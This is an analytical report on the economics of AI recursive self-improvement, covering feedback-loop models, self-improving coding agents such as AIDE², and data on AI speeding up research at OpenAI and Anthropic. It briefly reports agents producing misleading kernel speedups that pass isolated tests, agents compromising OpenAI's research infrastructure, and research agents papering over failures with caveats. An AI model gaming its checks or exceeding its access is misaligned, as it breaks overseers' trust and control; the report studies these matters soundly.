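The economist Charles Jones developed the underlying model in 1995 to describe technology in general, and several papers from 2026 apply versions of it to AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates a loop's strength by multiplying the effects along it. Suppose making kernels 1% faster lets a company run 0.5% more agents on the same chips, and 1% more agents find improvements 0.6% faster. The loop's strength is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Because the effects multiply, one weak link can make the whole loop weak. If the same improvement also helps through another route, the strengths of the two loops add up, so several weak loops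 can together exceed β.

Cunningham and colleagues show that even if a machine could design better machines than people can, an "intelligence explosion" wouldn't have to follow, because further progress may get harder faster than the machines improve. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that the explosion would certainly follow.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses the ratio of feedback to difficulty, which must exceed 1 for small improvements to grow from one round to the next. Rapid progress alone therefore doesn't prove that AI is accelerating its own development. A company that hires more researchers or buys more chips raises k, so its tools improve faster, but φ and β may stay the same. A loop that has just passed the threshold may also look like ordinary progress for some time.

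### Why the tool loop weakens

In the tool loop, φ equals the tool's share of the cycle. If builds take a fifth of the cycle, making the compiler 1% faster shortens the cycle by about 0.2%, so the agent completes about 0.2% more trials. If every trial is equally likely to find an improvement, φ is 0.2.

Let a be the time a trial spends on everything except the build, and let b be the build time at the start. One trial takes a + b/A, where b/A is the current build time. A one per cent rise in A increases the number of trials by (b/A) / (a + b/A) per cent, which is the build's current share of the cycle.

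That share shrinks as the tool improves. If it starts at 0.2, it falls to 0.11 after build speed doubles and to 0.06 after a fourfold speedup, as in the table above. Feedback strength falls with it, so φ must eventually drop below β as long as β is above zero. Even if β were only 0.1, the loop would stop accelerating soon after the first doubling.

The next table compares the tool loop with two other cases. It assumes that tools improve by 10% a year at the start and that β is 0.5, both of which are invented numbers.

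| Tool speed | No feedback | Tool loop, starting with φ = 0.2 | Constant φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10% a year | 10% a year | 10% a year |
| 2× | 7.1% | 7.9% | 12.3% |
| 4× | 5.0% | 5.9% | 15.2% |

In the tool loop, doubling the speed lets the agent run 1.11 times as many trials, but each trial achieves only 0.71 times as much. The growth rate falls to 10% × 1.11 × 0.71 = 7.9%. Without feedback it would fall to 7.1%, so feedback can be well worth having even when it is too weak to make growth accelerate.

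One objection is that once builds took only 6% of the cycle, a sensible engineer would switch from the compiler to speeding up measurement, which by then would take 15 of the 21 minutes. If agents could speed up every step equally, no step's share would shrink, and φ for the tools as a whole would stay high.

This is right, but some steps can't be sped up. A speed test has to run long enough to give a reliable result, and a reviewer needs time to read. As the other steps get faster, these take up a growing share of the cycle, which economists call the Baumol effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds the same effect in AI research. If AI makes some research tasks much cheaper but people still have to do the others, progress ends up depending on the people.

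### Cheaper AI and more agents

The compute loop works differently because a company can use the savings to run more agents. If OpenAI spent the 20% that GPT-5.6 Sol cut from its serving costs on agents that look for faster code, it could run 25% more of them. Each would run its own 30-minute cycle, so together they would complete 25% more trials, however the 30 minutes are split between thinking, building and measuring.

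By contrast, if the number of agents stayed the same and each one thought 25% faster, thinking would take 4 minutes instead of 5, and the number of trials would rise by only 3%.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes this with a simple equation. The amount of AI labour L is the number of chips C multiplied by their efficiency A, meaning the amount of AI work each chip does:

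L = C · A

With a fixed number of chips, a one per cent rise in efficiency gives one per cent more AI labour. This remains true after efficiency has doubled or quadrupled, so φ doesn't shrink as it does in the tool loop.

Progress grows less than proportionally with labour when agents duplicate one another's work, as Carlini's 16 agents did on the Linux kernel build. Growth models represent this duplication with an exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1. Multiplying labour by 1.25 multiplies progress by 1.25^λ, so if λ is 0.5, 25% more agents produce about 12% more progress. In Ord's equation, φ equals λ, so the compute loop accelerates if λ exceeds β.

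That conclusion assumes that AI does all the work and that every part of it gets cheaper. A single kernel may account for only a small share of a model's computing, as was the case with the one AlphaEvolve sped up for Gemini's training. Amdahl's law then limits the effect on A, and engineers have to keep finding new kernels to improve. The extra agents also need machines for building and measuring, and they will spend more time waiting if they have to share the existing ones. Cunningham and colleagues list the chips used for experiments as one possible bottleneck, along with human labour and training data.

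A company might not spend the savings on research. OpenAI, for example, can use cheaper inference to lower its prices or serve more customers, which helps the loop only if the extra revenue later pays for research.

### More agents or better agents

Tadepalli objects that the usual growth model treats more copies of an agent as interchangeable with a better agent. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

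Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. Extra work on one task can only partly make up for a shortage of work on another. Even with unlimited AI labour, the most research a company can do, as a multiple of what its people could do alone, is:

(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. If σ is 0, every task is equally indispensable, and the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law. If people are needed for a tenth of the tasks, research could be at most 10 times as fast when σ is 0, and at most 100 times as fast when σ is 0.5.

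Lasting acceleration therefore requires both that AI labour gets cheaper fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research (φ exceeds β) and that AI takes over human tasks fast enough to keep raising the limit. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks still done by people end up holding back the research. If AI takes over more tasks without getting cheaper, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing time.

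Faster compilers and kernels directly help only with the first condition, because they let the same model run on less chip time without making it more capable. They can help with the second if the company uses the saved chip time to train a better model. That model may write better kernels and may also be able to design measurements, which Luu found current models do poorly. The compute loop therefore has two branches, one that produces more agents within days and one that produces better agents after a long training run.

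Ord uses the term "labour explosion" rather than "intelligence explosion" for a scenario in which AI only becomes more efficient. He regards this scenario as a lower bound on what might happen, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that looked more promising.

### How long each round takes

A loop's strength determines how much each round adds, but its speed also depends on how long each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time. This could be very short when an agent edits its own software, and months or years when the improvement is a new model or chip.

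In Burtsev's model, growth depends heavily on how long each round takes. If feedback is 1.2 times as strong as difficulty, the effect of a small improvement grows by at most 20% per round. Over a year, it can grow by a factor of up to 1.44 (1.2²) with six-month rounds, or about 9 (1.2¹²) with one-month rounds. More chips or people can't push growth beyond this limit unless the rounds also get shorter.

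Faster builds and tests could therefore help more than you would expect from their own feedback strength, because they shorten each round of the compute loop. But Amdahl's law limits this gain. If training a new model takes three months and building its software takes a day, a faster compiler makes almost no difference.

In some growth models, AI's abilities become infinite at a definite date. Ord traces one version to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI systems speeding up computers. If computing speed first doubles in two years, the AI systems then work twice as fast and achieve the next doubling in one year, and the one after that in six months. The doubling times add up to four years, by which point speed has doubled infinitely many times.

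Ord shows that this result requires the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If they can't get shorter than some minimum, such as the time a reliable measurement takes, growth may be extremely fast but never becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literally infinite result. In practice, acceleration driven by shorter rounds should end once the rounds can't get much shorter.

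Improvements also spread between companies, so in Burtsev's model the AI industry as a whole can accelerate even if no company could do so by itself. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of feedback to difficulty of 0.6 from their own improvements, which is below the threshold of 1. If each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements, the ratio rises to 1.1.

Shared tools make this more plausible. Many AI companies use LLVM, PyTorch and Triton, so an improvement that one company contributes can speed up work at the others. But these companies keep much of their work on kernels and serving private, and most of the largest reported gains are in that work.

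### An agent that edits its own tools

Researchers have built small versions of such loops, in which an agent works on its own software. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) gave an agent its source code and told it to improve itself. The agent could change its tools, its instructions and how it divided up work, but the AI models behind it, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same.

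In each round, the researchers tested the newest version on a set of programming tasks. The best version so far then looked through the records of all earlier versions, picked an improvement and wrote it. Accuracy counted for half of a version's score, and cost and speed counted for a quarter each. The 15 rounds cost about $7,000.

At first, the agent had to write out a whole file again to change one line. It soon built an editor that changed only the relevant lines, and in round 9 it added a tool that uses the structure of the code to find where a name is defined. This is a small tool loop, because the agent used its new tools to work on the next version.

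The agent's best score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software problems, rose quickly at first and then more slowly:

| Rounds | Best score | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| Start to round 4 | 17% to 38% | 5.3 points |
| Round 4 to round 9 | 38% to 47% | 1.8 points |
| Round 9 to round 14 | 47% to 53% | 1.2 points |

With 50 tasks, each task is worth two points, so the last gain is three tasks. The scores also vary a lot. Round 13 scored 27%, and the next version scored 53%. The evidence for a slowdown after round 4 is fairly good, but the difference between the last two rows could easily be luck.

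Robeyns and colleagues suggest some reasons later rounds might gain less. The agent had trouble coming up with new and useful ideas, and its early ideas strongly influenced the later ones. Much of the early gain came from faster editing, which mattered because the agent had only five minutes for each task. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, the agent hardly improved. The model it used for reasoning was already good at such questions, and some of the agent's additions may have hindered it.

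### AIDE²

The AI company Weco AI announced a larger experiment, AIDE², on 14 July 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the full account Weco's researchers gave in September, describes one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed budget to improve programs, such as code that trains a small AI model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

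The research agent can see one set of scores while it works, but its grade comes from hidden tests. A rewrite replaces the current version only if its grade is higher. Because the budget stays the same, a higher grade has to come from a better method rather than more computing power.

The outer agent ran without human help for eight days and proposed 99 rewrites. Seven were improvements, and they raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

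Two of the changes resemble ones that human engineers make. The original agent nearly always refined its highest-scoring program, so it could spend its whole budget on variations of one idea. The final agent, AIDE85, divides its effort among five strategies and regularly tries a different strategy on the best program so far. The original also put its full work history into every prompt, while AIDE85 uses a short summary, which made its prompts up to about 50 times smaller by the end of a run. When the budget is in dollars, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts, and the compute loop works the same way.

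Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in choosing the rewrites. The numbers 47 and 85 are the steps at which each version appeared, and higher scores are better:

| Agent | Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | AI research code (FML-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
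| AIDE47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| AIDE85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Human-engineered | 1,511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

The gains are real, since they appear on tasks the loop never used. AIDE85 clearly beats the human-engineered agent on the programming contests, but the two are practically equal on the research code.

The later rewrites again gained less. Five of the seven came in the first 47 steps and two in the next 38. Only the programming contests show a clear gain after step 47, of 77 points compared with 177 before. One likely reason is that Weco started with a stripped-down version of an older agent, which left some fairly obvious improvements to find. Two other complete runs produced only two and four improvements.

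The loop didn't encourage cheating, which matters because false speedups would make any such loop useless. The agents were tested on GPU kernels, a kind of task the loop hadn't used. A speedup was misleading if the kernel looked faster when tested alone but lost more than half of its speedup, or crashed, when used to train a real model. The original agent produced misleading speedups in 55% of cases, the human-engineered agent in 39%, and AIDE85 in 32%. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the improvement.

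In one test, a better agent also made up for a weaker model. With a larger budget, AIDE85 running on Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on the programming contests, compared with 1,796 for the original agent running on the much stronger Claude Fable 5. But AIDE85 did not clearly improve Fable 5's results on the machine-learning contests.

### Do better agents make better improvers?

These results don't measure AIDE²'s feedback strength, because Weco's human-engineered agent, not the improved agents, did all the rewriting throughout the eight-day run. Each rewrite built on the previous one, as in ordinary engineering, so any good optimiser would be expected to raise the grade even if φ were zero. In the experiment by Robeyns and colleagues, the improved agent did the rewriting, but a single run can't show how well the original agent would have done in its place.

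Srikanth and colleagues tried to answer this directly with what they call an ignition test. They put AIDE47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-engineered agent in the same role. Both started by improving the same code, and each completed three runs of 50 steps.

The final grades were almost identical, averaging 0.780 for AIDE47 and 0.782 for the human-engineered agent. AIDE47 got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the other agent after about 40, which might mean that AIDE47 improves agents faster. But each had only three runs, because more would have cost too much, and the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

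The comparison also made feedback hard to detect, because the two agents started with similar abilities. Putting the original agent in charge would have provided a bigger contrast and shown more clearly whether the improvements up to step 47 made the agent better at making improvements. Noqta quotes Weco as saying in July that it was "not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

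## How much of AI development would faster tools speed up?

An automatic test graded every change that AIDE² made to its research agent. Much of the work at an AI company isn't graded automatically, and a lot of it doesn't involve compilers or kernels. The effect of faster tools on AI development depends on how researchers and their agents spend their time, and on what the company does with the chips that faster kernels free up.

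### Waiting for builds and waiting for training

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI sorted the work of its coding agents into six kinds: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and serving, analysing results, and communicating. In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were also giving much more technical help and monitoring many more training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of their output.

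These shares count tokens, not hours. An agent that waits 20 minutes for a build produces no tokens in that time, so the breakdown can't show how much time a faster compiler would save.

People probably spend less time waiting for builds than they used to. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A researcher with four agents can read one agent's results while another builds. The agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, or about 46 hours. If builds took a tenth of that time, a made-up figure, halving build time would free a little over two agent-hours per researcher per day. That would be useful, but the company can also get two more agent-hours by starting another agent, and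 a waiting agent costs little because the chips can serve other agents in the meantime.

AI research also differs from ordinary programming because many experiments involve training a model. If an experiment's code takes 5 minutes to build and its small model takes 4 hours to train, halving the build time would shorten the experiment by 1%, while kernels that ran 10% faster would shorten it by 9%.

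Build time may matter more in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. When the task is to write a program, scoring an attempt usually means building the program and running its tests, and a training run needs a huge number of attempts. In July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provides containers for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams adapted. The drop shows that this training depends on a lot of software besides the model. It is only an inference that faster builds would speed it up, because OpenAI doesn't say how much of the training time goes to building and testing.

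Agents also save researchers time when tools break. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell in 2026. One team stopped holding office hours and now works on improving its systems instead. Measurements of compiler speed wouldn't capture this gain.

### What agents can finish on their own

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave the agents.

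The rates vary a lot with the kind of work. The table also uses figures from the Russian report and from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and some of its categories are broader than others:

| Kind of work | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
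| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

The work closest to this report's subject is at the bottom, which is surprising given OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the company's production kernels and helped cut serving costs by 20%. The reason may be that rewriting kernels is only one part of the work on serving code, and is unusually easy to check. It is harder to test automatically whether a new feature breaks something in a large serving system. This explanation is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't break the 25% down further.

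A low success rate also matters less when failures do little harm. Only seven of AIDE²'s 99 rewrites were improvements, but the agent still ended up much better. A search for faster kernels can discard most of its candidates if the tests are good. But an agent that breaks a serving system takes up an engineer's afternoon.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's earlier data. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he notes that agents finished without help only 86% of tasks under 15 minutes, and that the longest tasks they finished 80% of the time would take a person about 15 minutes. METR had used a benchmark of coding tasks to estimate about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview at the same success rate. Naam admits that the tasks are different, but he thinks the gap is too large for that to fully explain it. He is probably right that benchmarks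 overstate how well agents do everyday research. But making an existing program faster is more like a benchmark task than most everyday research is, so his argument applies less to tool speedups.

### Who has the ideas and who checks the work

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge ideas and results, and decide whether to scale up a system. Its researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some researchers on pretraining, the first stage of training, had developed ideas with the agent Codex, and one said it had suggested important ones.

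The agents' work also needs checking. TechRadar reports that agents struggle with research judgement, software quality and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to fix. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention.

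A faster compiler wouldn't help with any of this. It may even lengthen the queue for review, since agents would produce more changes in a day. Maintainers of open-source compilers have already found that more changes from agents mean a longer queue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

### What a saving in compute is worth

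OpenAI also lists compute (chip time) as a limit on research, and thinks it may become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear. Faster kernels directly ease this limit.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that shows how much this might help. The rate of software progress is proportional to

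L^0.55 · C^0.45

where L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the compute available for research. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress. Doubling the labour alone makes progress only 1.46 times as fast, because the extra researchers have to share the same chips.

A kernel that saves chip time has the same effect as buying more chips. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If the same saving applied to all of a company's research compute, progress would be about 0.45% faster, and a year's worth of progress would arrive 1.6 days early. OpenAI's 20% saving pays for 25% more computing. If that applied to all research compute, progress would be about 11% faster, and a year's worth would arrive about five weeks early. This overstates OpenAI's gain, because the saving was in the cost of serving, and experiments use chips in other ways too.

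The saving would speed up progress more if AI also did the research labour. Then 25% more computing would provide 25% more labour and 25% more experiments, and progress would be 1.25 times as fast. The formula therefore implies that faster kernels become more valuable as companies automate more of their research, but its exponents are rough estimates.

There is some evidence that a company would use the savings this way. In August, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run Astra-class models. In the following week, reinforcement learning on those models used 59.2% less GPU capacity. Teams moved other experiments onto the freed chips and offset about 85% of the drop, which suggests that researchers have plenty of uses for spare chips.

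OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. By Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of compute would slow progress by about 15%, and losing 40% of people would slow it by about 24%. If the answers are sincere, the agents make a team's research roughly 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. People are bad at answering questions like this, so the result is only a rough check on other estimates.

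It does agree fairly well with one of them, *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on an AI safety forum. The post estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of overall progress. The rest comes from more training compute and data.

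Suppose faster engineering makes research labour as a whole 1.4 times as productive, a number invented for illustration. Algorithms then improve 1.4^0.55 = 1.2 times as fast. If algorithms account for 70% of progress, overall progress is 1.14 times as fast. A faster compiler enters at the start of this chain because it speeds up only part of the engineering. A faster kernel skips the first two steps because it adds compute for experiments.

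### How large the savings are compared with AI progress

The lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

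To match a 13-fold fall with savings of 1% each, a company would need about 255 of them in a year, or one every 34 hours. With savings of 20% each, it would need 11 or 12, about one a month.

But the 13-fold figure measures prices, which fall for other reasons too. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. The price of a given level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Chips also get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove the effects of hardware prices and competition, and finds that better algorithms lower the cost of running models about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training algorithms become about six times as efficient each year.

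| Measure | Change per year | Savings of 1% needed to match it | Savings of 20% needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a given score | 13-fold | 255 | 11.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | 6-fold | 178 | 8 |
| Cost of running models, without cheaper hardware and competition | 3-fold | 109 | 5 |

At the lowest of these rates, OpenAI's 20% equals about two and a half months of ordinary progress, and Google's 1% about three days. OpenAI doesn't say how long its work took.

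The sixfold figure probably doesn't include gains from faster kernels. Researchers usually measure training efficiency by the number of operations a model needs, and a faster kernel performs the same operations in less time. If the sixfold figure uses this measure, kernel gains come on top of it.

Kernels also have a limit that algorithms may not. For most operations in NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench, the theoretical minimum time is about a tenth of what optimised PyTorch code takes. Even if a company replaced ordinary PyTorch code with perfect kernels everywhere, it would get a one-time gain about equal to eleven months of falling AI prices. The big AI companies have already made part of that tenfold gain. To go further, they need methods that require less calculation or store fewer digits, such as the better cache compression that Claude found in the *Infrathon* tests, which is algorithm research.

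In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had usually estimated. Yet he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if most of the compute goes to finding better algorithms rather than to the final training run. In that case, faster kernels would help mainly by reducing the computing time each experiment needs.

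Kaplan's comparison of models supports the same conclusion. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and lower is better. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137. Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference. It requires the model to write out enormous numbers of attempts, so a kernel that makes inference cheaper should also make this part of training cheaper.

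### Whether AI research has already sped up

In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, based on internal data and about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this acceleration, and thinks AI probably caused most of it. It saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data came in.

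METR received figures on how efficiently Anthropic uses its chips and how much it costs to run its models. These figures could have shown how much of the acceleration came from faster kernels, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version. So outsiders can't tell whether faster tools account for a tenth of the acceleration or hardly any of it.

Tadepalli says METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, but he puts the share below 50% once growth in research compute is counted. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has good reason to give them more compute, and some of the extra progress comes from that compute. His correction makes kernels look more important, because a faster kernel is one way to get more research compute. The connection to kernels is an inference, since he counts chips.

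OpenAI's data show less acceleration. On its own index of this kind, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 1.17 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024, although the two figures cover different periods and models. OpenAI's measure of pretraining loss improved much faster in 2026, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

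The amount of code written is a poorer measure of speedup. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation, which assumes that each new line is worth as much as an old one. That assumption is doubtful because agents tend to write more code than a task needs.

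### Forecasts and what they imply for tools

Some forecasters expect the acceleration to continue. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away, and quotes a similar estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd. Todd thinks Claude could lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Neither forecast is about compilers or kernels, but if they are right, the cost of research would be almost entirely chip time, and each 1% a company saved on chips would buy about 1% more research. Tools would then matter much more than they do now, at least until kernels came close to the hardware's limits.

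Naam expects very fast progress but no explosion. He estimates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In the growth model, that suggests a ratio of feedback to difficulty of 0.1 to 0.2, where the threshold is 1. Faster tools would raise the ratio a little, because the strengths of separate loops add up, but their feedback would have to be far stronger than anyone has measured to reach the threshold. Under this forecast, each tool speedup is useful in itself but does little to bring about the next one.

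METR and Naam disagree partly because they looked at different companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says he uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI. His estimate therefore misses the company where the acceleration may be strongest. METR studied Anthropic from the inside but can't show most of what it saw, so readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

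Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithms improve only as companies invest more in compute. In their model, the length of task that AI can handle grows in proportion to compute, and software can't take off on a fixed number of chips. This result follows from the assumption, so it isn't evidence against such a takeoff. If the assumption holds, a faster kernel would act like a one-time increase in the number of chips, and progress would still slow once that number stopped growing.

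A team at Princeton led by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, working with researchers at other institutions, ran the most direct test of the sceptics' case. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues), the team gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of credit and six days to work. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

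The two agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them because of results from poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never really changed course. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats to the paper instead of trying something else. Both stopped with more than half of their budget unspent.

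The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and plan to repeat the test with newer models and better supporting software.

Faster tools wouldn't have helped these agents, which had time and money left over but lacked the judgement to use them. But Kirgis and colleagues expect quick progress in work on efficiency, because the results are easy to check, and they say companies already use agents for it productively. They doubt that such gains will lead to explosive progress, since Amdahl's law would limit the effect if other bottlenecks in research remain. In the near term, then, cheaper inference and training would mostly let human researchers run more of the experiments they had already thought of.
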